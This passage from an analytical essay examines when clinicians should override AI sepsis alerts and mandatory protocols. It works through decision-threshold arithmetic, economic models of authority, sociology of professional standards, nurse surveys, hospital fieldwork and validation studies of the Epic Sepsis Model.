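Only the ratio of D to c matters, so the units can be anything. If D = 20 and c = 1, invented values for a fairly safe treatment that patients with sepsis badly need, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A clinician who puts the chance of sepsis at 10% should therefore comply, even though she thinks the alert is probably wrong and will be right about that nine times out of ten. If needless treatment is dangerous for this patient, so that c = 10, the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33%, and the same clinician should override.

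The alert is evidence of sepsis. If 15% of alerts are correct and she knows nothing else about the patient, then q is 15% and she should comply when c = 1. To bring q below 4.8%, she needs an observation at least three and a half times as likely in a patient without sepsis as in one with it. If half of the alerts are correct, the observation must be at least twenty times as likely. So the more often alerts are correct, the stronger the evidence she needs to dispute one.

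Nobody at a bedside knows these numbers precisely, and a clinician who says 3% may be wrong, so managers could reasonably prefer to have a committee estimate them calmly in advance. But a committee has to use values of c and D for a typical patient, and a clinician may object because this patient isn't typical.

### When the step itself is wrong

Raising c can't fully account for the danger of a treatment. In the formula above, c counts only when the patient doesn't have the condition, so a clinician who is certain of the diagnosis must comply however high c is. That is wrong for a dialysis patient like Hart's, whom the treatment could harm even if the alert was accurate.

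Disputing the action therefore needs a term of its own. Let h be the harm that the prescribed step would do to this patient whether or not the prediction is right. The expected harm of complying becomes (1 − q)c + h, and overriding is better when

q < (c + h)/(c + D).

With D = 20, c = 1 and h = 10, the threshold is 11/21, or 52%. When h exceeds 20, overriding is better even if sepsis is certain.

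An override of this kind usually replaces the prescribed step with another, as it did for Hart's patient. A substitute makes D smaller, because D then covers only the harm that the substitute fails to prevent. If the substitute prevents half the harm and causes none of its own, D falls to 10. With h still at 10, the threshold reaches 100%.

Figures on the alert's accuracy can't settle a disagreement about h. Meehl's evidence doesn't help much either, unless someone has built and tested a formula for how patients like this one respond to the treatment. But clinicians can get h wrong too. A doctor who once saw a patient struggle for breath after an infusion may overestimate the danger for years.

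### A thousand alerts

A hospital's override policy applies to all its patients, so it should be judged by the overall results of clinicians' overrides. Suppose a ward receives 1,000 alerts and 15% are correct, roughly the rate some hospitals have measured for sepsis. That makes 150 true alerts and 850 false ones. Suppose also that clinicians who are allowed to override wrongly dismiss 5% of the true alerts (7.5 patients) and rightly dismiss 60% of the false ones (510 patients).

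A mandate that everyone obeys leads to 850 needless treatments and no missed cases, while discretion leads to 340 needless treatments and 7.5 missed cases. Discretion therefore spares 510 patients a needless treatment but delays treatment for 7.5 others. It does less harm overall unless a missed case is more than 510/7.5 = 68 times as harmful as a needless treatment. With D = 20 and c = 1, the total harm is 850 under the mandate and 490 under discretion.

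The result is sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one at a time and keeps the other figures as they were.

| Change | A missed case must be this many times as harmful for the mandate to win | Better policy if it is 20 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | Discretion |
| Clinicians wrongly dismiss 20% of true alerts | 17 | Mandate |
| Clinicians rightly dismiss only 15% of false alerts | 17 | Mandate |
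| Half of all alerts are correct | 12 | Mandate |

Changing the ratio of harms can also reverse the result. If the required step is a blood test with c = 0.1, a missed case is 200 times as harmful as a needless test, and the mandate does better in every row. This overstates the mandate's advantage, because skipping a test delays treatment only if nobody notices the infection some other way. If needless treatment is dangerous, with c = 10, the ratio is 2 and discretion does better in every row. This is a good argument for requiring the lactate test while leaving the decision about fluids to a clinician.

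A hospital can estimate the 68 from its own records by counting how many false alerts staff dismissed for each true one they dismissed. The count will probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because a patient whose alert was dismissed may get fewer tests, and some missed infections will never be diagnosed. Clinicians can't improve both of their rates just by being more sceptical, because someone who dismisses more false alerts will usually dismiss more true ones too, unless she has better information.

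### Penalties on one side

Discipline changes the clinician's incentives without changing what is best for the patient. Suppose that a hospital punishes staff who override an alert that proves correct, but never those who comply with one that proves false. If the penalty is F = 20, in the same units as the harm to patients, a wrong override now counts as D + F = 40 for the clinician, and her threshold falls from 4.8% to 1/41, or 2.4%.

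For a patient with a 3% chance of sepsis, the expected harm is 0.6 if the clinician overrides the protocol and 0.97 if she complies, so overriding is better for him. But the penalty raises her own expected loss from overriding to 1.2, so she complies. Every patient whose risk lies between 2.4% and 4.8% likewise gets a treatment that is, on balance, bad for him, and a compliance dashboard records each of these cases as a success.

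The hospital could restore the original threshold by dropping the penalty for honest mistakes. It could also punish needless compliance, and a penalty of 1 would be enough to balance the penalty of 20 for mistaken overrides. That would be harder to defend, though, and a hospital is unlikely to discipline nurses for obeying its own protocol.

One-sided discipline has a rationale if clinicians are overconfident. A nurse who estimates the risk at 2.4% when it is close to 5% would override too often without the penalty, and F = 20 roughly corrects her error. The claim that experts find too many exceptions gives managers some reason to expect errors in this direction. But the same penalty distorts the decisions of nurses whose estimates are accurate, and managers can't set it sensibly without knowing how large the typical error is.

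### Formal authority and real authority

The arithmetic so far takes the clinician's estimate as given. But the quality of that estimate depends on how closely she has examined the patient, and she has less reason to look closely if her conclusion won't affect what happens. Economists have studied this effect in organisations generally.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A superior who lacks information will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority. For example, an experienced nurse has real authority when a doctor orders whatever the nurse suggests over the phone.

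In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several options is best, and the two may prefer different options. The superior finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, which depends on effort. If the superior has the right to decide, the subordinate works up to the point where

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where b is what the subordinate gains from getting the preferred option and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. A higher E means that the superior overrules more often, so the subordinate puts in less effort. Giving the subordinate the right to decide encourages initiative, but the superior loses control.

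Applied to hospitals, the model implies that clinicians who expect managers to overrule them will examine patients less carefully. But this holds only where nobody knows the right action in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and closer checks improve behaviour. Much of the dispute over compliance dashboards is about which description fits. Managers treat a missed antibiotic as a known failure that monitoring can reduce, while clinicians who override the protocol think their job was to work out what that patient needed.

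In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may also withhold information, because a better-informed superior will overrule more often. This is one possible explanation for the lactate orders that Ochsner's staff placed and then cancelled. Nurses who explain an objection risk having a manager reject it, but they usually get their way if they quietly cancel the order.

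Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with little time checks a subordinate's proposal only cursorily and is more likely to approve it, so urgency ought to give bedside clinicians more say. Hospitals have instead responded to the urgency of sepsis by deciding what to do before the patient arrives. Their model excludes that response because it assumes that nobody can describe the options in advance, so the model applies best to patients whom the protocol's designers didn't foresee.

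Aghion and Tirole also analyse a compromise they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior reviews the decision afterwards and reverses it only if enough is at stake to justify doing so. In a hospital, a nurse might decline to follow the protocol at once, and a senior doctor might review the patient within the hour. This works when staff can still take the skipped step later. It works less well if an infusion has already been given, or if the review comes the next morning, when the lost time can't be recovered.

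Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI system in the superior's place. With probability E, the AI finds the option the organisation prefers, at no extra cost. People work less when the AI has the final decision, because it will often make their effort irrelevant, and they may "fall asleep at the wheel". They also work less when they keep the final decision, if they like the AI's choices and can fall back on them.

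Suppose the clinician's preferred option gives the hospital 90% of the best possible result, and the hospital's preferred option is worth half as much to her as her own. Under their simplest cost function, if the software finds the answer half the time, the hospital gets 80% of the best result when she has the final decision and about 73% when the software has it. If the software finds the answer 95% of the time, the figures are 92% and 95%, so the software should decide. The hospital would get 90% with no software at all, more than under either arrangement with the weaker system, because the cost function assumes that a clinician working alone always finds the answer, which isn't true in any emergency department.

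The paper finds that, under some conditions, an organisation gains from deliberately using less reliable software, or software biased towards options its staff dislike, because staff then work harder. It would be wrong for a hospital to run a worse sepsis alert to keep its nurses attentive, but it could pursue the same aim harmlessly by asking them to record their own assessment before they see the score.

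The larger problem is that the basic model has no false alarms. The software either finds the right option or recommends nothing, whereas a sepsis alert appears for many patients who don't have sepsis. A later part of the paper lets the software recommend inferior options some of the time, which is closer to what happens in a hospital, but the clinician in the model still can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one by examining the patient. Being able to do so is the main reason for allowing overrides. Athey's broader advice is easier to accept. She told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

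### Professions, managers and standards

Economists treat the right to decide as something an organisation hands out to get good results, but many clinicians think it already belongs to them. In *Professionalism*, the sociologist Eliot Freidson (2001) describes three ways of controlling work. Consumers control it in a free market, managers in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers in a profession. In Freidson's pure form of professionalism, experts organise their own work without directives from management. The usual justification is that complex and uncertain work goes best when trained people close to the problem have discretion.

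On this view, an override is partly a dispute about who governs medical work, so better software won't end it. A doctor may object to a mandate because management issued it, even when the alert is right. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* (1988) described a similar struggle as employers and public insurers set up programmes to manage costs, quality and "ultimately, physicians". Freidson maintained throughout the 1980s that physicians still dominated medicine, individually or collectively.

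Freidson's theory concerns the profession's collective control of its work. When a committee of doctors writes a sepsis protocol, the profession keeps that control while the doctor on duty loses some, so the theory doesn't clearly favour either the committee or the doctor. It helps nurses even less, because they often answer to doctors as well as managers. In the same issue of the *Milbank Quarterly*, *Theories at the Crossroads* objected that medicine had never achieved dominance in a number of industrialised countries. Professional control may therefore owe more to national history than to the nature of medical work. A profession's claim to govern itself is also not evidence that self-government benefits patients.

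*A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) uses a classification of four types of standard that Timmermans developed with Marc Berg. A sepsis programme contains all four. The definition of sepsis is a terminological standard, the specification of the alert screen is a design standard, the list of steps is a procedural standard, and the compliance target is a performance standard. A clinician may accept three of these and oppose the fourth, and a dispute that both sides describe as being "about the AI" may be about the compliance target.

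Experts often write standards, but Timmermans and Epstein point out that a standard can become an alternative to expert authority because it places authority in rules instead of credentialed people. People also tend to stop noticing standards once they are in place, which makes them slow and difficult to change. Staff will therefore probably keep encountering an outdated threshold or a badly worded button long after everyone who uses it knows about the problem. This also raises the question of who can hold the people who set the threshold to account.

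Berg and Timmermans argued in 1997 that medical protocols work across many hospitals only because staff keep adjusting them to local conditions. If so, a hospital that eliminated all overrides would probably make its protocol work less well. The argument is plausible when a nurse delays a blood test by twenty minutes while the patient is in the scanner. It is less reassuring when a nurse skips the test, because an outside observer may not be able to tell whether the nurse had a good reason or was cutting corners.

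Timmermans and Epstein decline to call standards good or bad in themselves and ask for careful study of what each one does. That may not help a manager who has to choose a policy this year, and a theory that allows for different results from different standards is hard to disprove. But the arithmetic of the thousand alerts leads to much the same position. Whether a mandate or discretion does less harm depends on how accurate the alert is, how well clinicians tell true alerts from false ones, and how dangerous the required step is. All of these can differ between two wards of the same hospital.

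## What surveys and fieldwork find

Reporters hear about the disputes that somebody wants to discuss, but surveys can also reach nurses who would never call a reporter. In principle, a survey could show how often nurses disagree with a protocol, what they do about it and what happens to them afterwards. Pollsters have questioned clinicians about AI many times since 2024, but they have mostly asked about trust, training and time saved, and seldom about overriding protocols.

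### Scores that nurses cannot change

National Nurses United surveyed its own members between 18 January and 4 March 2024, and more than 2,300 registered nurses replied. Half said their employer used software to determine patients' acuity (how ill they are) and predict how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the computer's measurement did not match their own assessment. About 12% of nurses had computer-generated hand-offs between shifts, and 48% of the nurses whose employers used these said they did not match their own assessment.

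In hospitals using devices that capture images or sound to score pain or assess wounds, 29% of nurses said they could not change the software's assessment. In hospitals using a score to predict a patient's outcome, risk of a complication or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the score to reflect their judgement. A sepsis score is one example of such a predictive score.

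The 69% is mostly about staffing. A nurse who thinks the software has underrated her patients wants another colleague on the shift and isn't disputing a treatment. The 40% is more relevant, but being unable to change a score doesn't mean being unable to override the protocol attached to it. At Ochsner Health, bedside staff can't change the sepsis score, but the alert has a button for disregarding the protocol. A hospital might have a good reason to lock the score, since analysts can't check a model's accuracy if staff have edited its predictions.

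Later writers have overstated these results. In *Risky Business*, an article in the union's magazine, Hwang (2024) wrote that 29% of nurses could not override the system when they disagreed with AI software, but did not mention that the figure came only from hospitals with image and sound devices. Nogueira and Gleason went further in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, writing in a nursing journal that "most can't override the algorithm", although both of the union's figures are below half.

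The union doesn't explain in its release how it chose or reached the nurses. A random sample of 2,300 members would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for the possibility that annoyed nurses were more likely to reply. If one nurse in five has clashed with the software, and these nurses are four times as likely as the others to reply, they will make up half of the replies, however many there are. The union was also bargaining over AI and protesting against it at the time, and its members knew its position. On the other hand, nurses may tell their union things they would leave out of an employer's survey.

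### Whether overriding feels safe

Black Book Research, a market research firm that covers health technology, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, only 38% felt safe overriding AI. The margin of error for so small a sample is nearly seven points either way, even if the firm picked respondents at random. "Safe" is also vague, since a nurse might fear discipline, a lawsuit or harm to the patient.

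The other answers suggest that the worry is at least partly about managers. Of the nurses, 51% said that AI-derived data was used in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said that managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. Another question found that 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. Even where an override is allowed, it may require ten minutes of typing and a conversation with the quality department, which could deter a nurse on a busy night.

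Nurses also worry about following the software. The Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, surveyed 485 registered nurses in 2026, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Nursing survey calls attention to care quality, safety, AI concerns*. Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted article that relays the Boston Globe's reporting, reports that 81% worried about being held legally responsible if AI-generated advice harmed a patient. Only 38% said their facilities used AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 43% of the nurses had this worry but did not report that their facilities used AI, so their worry can't be based on experience with the software on their own ward.

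The Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, hired an outside pollster, Beacon Research, for its *2025 State of Massachusetts Nursing Survey* (2025). An outside firm can improve the sampling and wording, but the client still has a say in what to ask and which answers to publicise. The union released the 2026 results during a campaign for limits on the number of patients per nurse.

### Doctors and executives

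Surveys of doctors have mainly asked about adopting AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected responses from 1,692 American doctors between 15 January and 2 February. According to the summary, over 80% use AI professionally, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In the detailed results, 72% reported at least one use. The most common was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis.

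The published results don't cover overriding, mandates or discipline. Only 24% of the doctors worked in hospitals, so most would rarely see an inpatient sepsis alert. But 85% of the doctors wanted a role in decisions to adopt AI; 55% wanted to be consulted and 30% wanted to be responsible. Doctors ranked a clear legal framework for liability first among seven regulatory changes that would increase their trust. These answers are consistent with doctors expecting to choose their tools, which nurses working under standing orders can seldom do.

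Surveys of executives don't address these disputes directly either. Sage Growth Partners, a consultancy, surveyed 101 senior hospital leaders (Pennic, 2025, *Sage Growth Partners Report*). The American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?* (2025) reports that 38% agreed that AI algorithms are robust enough to rely on, 36% disagreed and 27% were neutral. More than a third therefore shared the nurses' doubts, but they were answering about AI in general. An executive who distrusts algorithms may still want every sepsis alert followed because Medicare scores hospitals on compliance with the sepsis bundle.

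Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells clinical reference software, asked administrators and providers whether they agreed that AI will significantly improve healthcare within five years. Among administrators, 48% strongly agreed, compared with 34% of providers. In total, 94% of administrators and 80% of providers agreed or strongly agreed, so the two groups differ much less in their hopes for the technology than the reported disputes might suggest.

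Sponsors can also change a result in the headline. Carta Healthcare, which sells hospitals data services that combine AI with clinical staff, surveyed hospital technology executives in 2026. HIT Consultant reports that 81% rated clinicians' involvement in the design and deployment of AI as mostly or vitally important. The company titled its own release *81% of Health System IT Leaders Say Clinicians Must Stay in Control*. However, an executive can want nurses involved in designing a protocol and still expect them to follow it once it is finished.

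### Training, and who counts as a user

In a 2026 survey by the careers site Nurse.org, reported in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with some exposure to AI called their employer's training inadequate. Pearson (2026), in *As AI becomes integral to nursing, AI involvement becomes key*, cites findings from the *2026 State of Nursing Report* by Incredible Health, a nurse-hiring company, that 46% of nurses had received no AI training in the past year and one in five had seen tools introduced into their work without notice. Only 8% said their organisation had clearly explained what it expected them to do with AI. Nurses without that guidance may not know whether they are allowed to override an alert.

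Other polls found similar results. In a poll by the publisher Elsevier across 118 countries, 46% of the 692 nurses surveyed thought their organisation provided adequate training, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*. *Nearly 60% of Nurses Don't Feel Fully Trained on the Tech* (Wiley, 2026) reports that 40.5% of 465 nurses surveyed by Carrington College felt fully trained on the technology their role required. The college has an obvious interest in finding a training gap, but its figure is close to the others.

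The same surveys disagree wildly about how many nurses use AI:

| Pollster | What counted as use | Share of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse.org | Used an AI tool at work in the past 30 days | 25% |
| Elsevier | Uses AI tools for work | 41% |
| Incredible Health | Uses AI | 44% |
| Carrington College | Has used an AI tool at work at least once | 68% |
| Black Book Research | Uses AI in health records and decision support | 77% |

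Wording explains some of the gap in how many nurses report using AI. A nurse who gets sepsis alerts all day may not think of herself as using AI, because nobody told her that the alerts rely on a model. Sampling probably explains much of the rest, and it can also affect the results of other questions. In Nurse.org's survey, 53% of users trusted AI to support safe patient care, compared with 12% of non-users, for an overall figure of 22%. If 77% of the nurses had been users, as in Black Book's sample, and each group had answered the same way, the overall figure would have been 44%.

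Universities have less commercial interest in the results. *Nurses' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Practice* (Lansdowne, Sperling and colleagues, 2026) reports that most nurses surveyed in a large university-affiliated health system in the south-eastern United States had limited exposure to either generative or predictive AI. Many answers about "AI" in the larger polls may therefore concern chatbots, note-taking software or something the nurse has only read about.

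### Working around the software at NHS Direct

Watching staff at work can reveal things they leave out of questionnaires. Some of the best fieldwork on clinicians and compulsory software is two decades old and concerns NHS Direct, a telephone advice line that Britain's National Health Service opened in 1998. Nurses answered the calls, much as they do on Kaiser's advice lines. They worked through questions in a program called the Clinical Assessment System, which then recommended a response such as home care, a doctor's appointment or an ambulance. The program followed rules written by experts and did not learn from data.

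Managers of telephone triage wanted a caller to get the same advice from any nurse at any hour. *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues, 2005) found that nurses used the triage software in different ways and put their own expertise first, so callers got an individual service. *Knowledge, technology and nursing* (Hanlon, Strangleman and colleagues, 2005) described how the two groups reasoned differently. Managers saw the software as a way to standardise the conversation between nurse and caller, while nurses treated it as a tool and put practice and experience first.

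O'Cathain and colleagues (2004) interviewed 24 NHS Direct nurses about their decision-support software. The nurses looked for agreement between their own decision and the software's, but were ready to override it if necessary. They valued it as a safety net and relied on it more when a call fell outside their clinical knowledge. A children's nurse, for example, might follow it closely for a man with chest pain and hardly at all for a feverish toddler. This approach is sensible if nurses judge their own limits well, but the interviews can't show whether they do.

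A nurse can also make the program's recommendation match her own judgment by shaping what she enters. She decides which symptom to start from, how to phrase a question and whether a hesitant answer counts as a yes. If the recommendation still looks wrong, she can change answers until the program gives the advice she has already settled on, and the record then shows no disagreement.

NHS Direct's managers kept to their policy of using the program to standardise the service. Greatbatch and colleagues predicted that the policy would have only limited success, partly because of nurses' professional beliefs and partly because rules capture only some of what experts do. By 2014, NHS 111 had replaced NHS Direct. Its calls go first to trained call handlers, most without clinical qualifications, who follow software and can pass a caller to a clinician. This left fewer people at the first point of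 contact with the training to dispute a recommendation. Cost was a large part of the reason for the change, so it would be wrong to treat it as management's response to the nurses' workarounds.

### The nurses who carried the alerts at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. Its designers had nurses from the rapid response team watch the risk scores on a tablet, read the patient's chart and phone the emergency doctor, instead of sending alerts straight to the doctor. The doctor then decided whether to treat for sepsis.

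This meant that a nurse who had not seen the patient was phoning a doctor, who often had seen them, to suggest that the doctor might have missed something. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied how staff made the arrangement work. They call the nurses' contribution repair work, meaning the effort of mending the routines and relationships that a new tool disrupts. Nurses gathered information from the chart before calling, and thought about when to call and how to put the message to a busy doctor without seeming to give orders. This work was not part of the model, so measuring the model's accuracy would not capture it.

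Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 15 emergency doctors and rapid response nurses about Sepsis Watch for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The clinicians knew little about machine learning, and their trust in the system depended on how accurate and useful it had seemed in their own experience. Nurses devised their own ways of communicating, which helped the system become established. Several of the researchers had helped build or run Sepsis Watch, which gave them excellent access but may have made some colleagues less critical of it.

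Under Duke's arrangement, a nurse and a doctor discussed the alert, and either could bring up a fact that the model lacked. This took a skilled nurse's time on every case. It also gave nurses some discretion that the protocol didn't mention, because a nurse who doubts a score can read the chart more slowly or let the doctor finish with another patient before calling. If a hospital bought the same software but sent the alerts directly to doctors' phones, the doctors might well receive the system differently.

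Patients died less often when a clinician promptly confirmed an alert from the sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed clinicians who used the system. The clinicians saw themselves as working in partnership with it and not as being replaced by it in making judgements. They came to trust it through experience, endorsement by experts they respected, and a design that left room for their autonomy. One of the researchers, Suchi Saria, founded the company that markets the technology, but the finding is still plausible because these clinicians could examine the patient and reject the alert. The interviews don't show how they would have felt about a hard stop.

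Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital as they used AI to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate bone age. The software often contradicted their first impression without giving reasons. Radiologists in only one department consistently worked the AI's results into their final judgement, and they did it by taking time to test the software's claim against their own. In the other two departments, AI was part of the workflow but influenced diagnoses inconsistently.

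Wells and Park (2026) ran focus groups with nurses about their work, then examined three products in depth, for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. They excluded older scores based on fixed rules, so their study provides little evidence about protocols like those for sepsis. Rossetti (2026) quotes nurses from a national sample, one of whom welcomed AI but wanted "some built-in component for clinical judgment". These are opinions about how tools should work, and researchers would have to observe the same nurses on a ward to find out what they do when an alert interrupts them.

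Most of the field studies covered one or a few sites, usually hospitals confident enough to let researchers in. Staff may also be more careful than usual when observed. Such studies can show that a practice exists and how it works, but not what share of alerts nurses across a country quietly ignore, or whether patients do better or worse as a result.

### Disagreement that leaves no record

Clinicians who disagree with a protocol can usually avoid a confrontation. Nogueira and Gleason describe a home-care nurse, Maria, who had three false alarms in a month from a patient's remote monitor and began checking whether alerts were real before responding. This kind of delay is hard to distinguish from being busy. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to skip a test can ask a doctor on the shift who is known to dislike the alerts. At Ochsner, staff placed lactate orders and then cancelled them.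 Adam Hart got a different treatment for his dialysis patient because a doctor happened to agree with him, and neither published account mentions any change to the protocol afterwards.

Koppel and colleagues (2008) catalogued this sort of behaviour with another compulsory system in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. Nurses were supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. The researchers identified 15 types of workaround across five hospitals. Some nurses scanned spare copies of patients' barcodes that they had stuck on carts and doorframes or carried on a belt ring. The system then recorded a bedside identity check, though the nurse may have been in the corridor. The researchers also listed 31 causes, including crinkled barcodes, dead batteries and emergencies. Much of the apparent disobedience therefore came from equipment that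 got in the way of the work.

Black Book's poll suggests that such habits have carried over to AI. Of the nurses polled, 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 52% had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. These figures are rough because the poll had only 202 respondents. Some of the changes may be what managers wanted, since giving antibiotics earlier to avoid a flag serves the protocol's purpose. Recording an assessment as complete before doing it, however, makes the chart look better without improving care.

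When staff hide their disagreement with a protocol, managers can't write recurring exceptions into it, and they also misjudge how well it works. Suppose the record shows 90 patients treated after an alert, but staff quietly cancelled the treatment for 15 of them. If the treatment lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points, and the 15 were otherwise like the rest, an analyst who trusts the record will find a benefit of only about 3.3 points. The analyst could instead overestimate the benefit if staff cancelled mainly for patients who were never very ill, since their good recoveries would count in the protocol's favour.

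Time spent on false alarms is also easy to miss. Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser intensive care nurse, told Hwang that following up false alerts could take him close to an hour, including a call to the attending doctor and reports from both of them. He said he finds the sickest patients by asking other nurses whether they are worried about anyone. If his unit's patients do well, the alerts may get credit on a dashboard for results that came partly from those conversations.

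A third of the nurses in Black Book's poll said they had become less willing to report a near miss, an error caught before it harmed anyone. That should worry managers more than a low compliance score. Nurses who don't report are protected from scrutiny, and nobody can tell until a patient is hurt whether they skipped a step for a good reason or forgot it.

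## What hospital records show about alerts, overrides and mandatory protocols

Hospital records are less reliable when staff quietly cancel orders or tick boxes early, but they cover far more patients than any reporter or fieldworker could follow. Researchers have used these records to check how often alerts are right, how often clinicians are right to override them, and whether patients do better when protocols are mandatory.

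### How often an alert is right

Most of the checks concern the Epic Sepsis Model, the score behind Ochsner's alerts. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The figures that matter most to a clinician facing an alert are the share of alerts that are correct and the model's sensitivity, which is the share of patients with sepsis whom it identifies.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 of those stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709. For every 100 patients flagged, about 12 had sepsis, and about 25 others developed sepsis without an alert.

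Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so fewer than 3 in 100 alerts were for a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Epic had reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. The Michigan researchers found that it did so only 63% of the time; chance alone would give 50%. One of them, Karandeep Singh, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh thought this definition was imprecise and of little use to a hospital or its patients, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

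Epic disputed the study's conclusions. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, it said Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but Michigan's threshold missed 67% of cases, and a higher one would have missed more. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A correct alert is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version again on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted every score up to discharge, but only 62% of the time when they counted just the scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

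They then discarded every score produced after the first sign that clinicians were considering sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. The figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance. At that stage 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as if a nurse had picked patients at random, since 4.9% of all the patients in the study developed sepsis.

The drop probably occurred because the score rose partly in response to what doctors had already done. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Some of the drop may also reflect how little a patient's record contains early in a stay. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing patients with similar numbers of orders.

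An alert may therefore not be independent evidence in a dispute. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture as a precaution, and the order raises the score and triggers an alert to the nurse. If the nurse treats the alert as a second opinion, she counts the doctor's suspicion twice. A manager who cites the score against a clinician who doubts it makes the same mistake.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in late 2022. It replaced the weighted formula with a large set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version, which had performed badly in Michigan.

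Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the first version at the same sensitivity.

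Two other studies ran the new version silently, so its alerts could not influence anyone's treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits to nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, formerly Partners HealthCare. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model had not been retrained locally.

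| Study | Version | Of 100 patients flagged, had sepsis | Did not | Of 100 patients with sepsis, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2021) | First | 12 | 88 | 33 |
| Kamran and colleagues, before sepsis criteria were met | First | 8 | 92 | 38 |
| Kamran and colleagues, before any test or treatment | First | 5 | 95 | 20 |
| Wong and colleagues (2026), Michigan | Second | 13 | 87 | 60 |
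| Wong and colleagues (2026), Oregon | Second | 26 | 74 | 60 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second | 11 | 89 | 82 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second | 15 | 85 | 62 |

In Michigan, which tested both versions, the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 12% to 13% between 2021 and 2026. The new version caught nearly twice as large a share of sepsis cases, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. A nurse there would have noticed little change in how often alerts were wrong, while managers could cite a real improvement in detection.

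The new version also depends less on the doctor's suspicion. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first relevant order, the model still ranked patients correctly 80% to 90% of the time. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant drop, but in their results the figure fell from 89% to 75% when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

Performance varies considerably between hospital departments. At Mass General Brigham, the model ranked patients correctly 90% of the time in emergency departments, 82% on wards and 76% in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. Alerts on the wards aren't necessarily false more often than those in emergency departments, because sepsis may be more common on the wards. In the four-system study, the model ranked patients less well in Oregon than at a public hospital in Cleveland, but more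 of Oregon's alerts were correct because more of its patients had sepsis.

No more than half of the sepsis alerts at Mass General Brigham were correct at any threshold, so a mandate to treat every flagged patient would mean treating mostly people without sepsis.

### Counting patients and counting alerts

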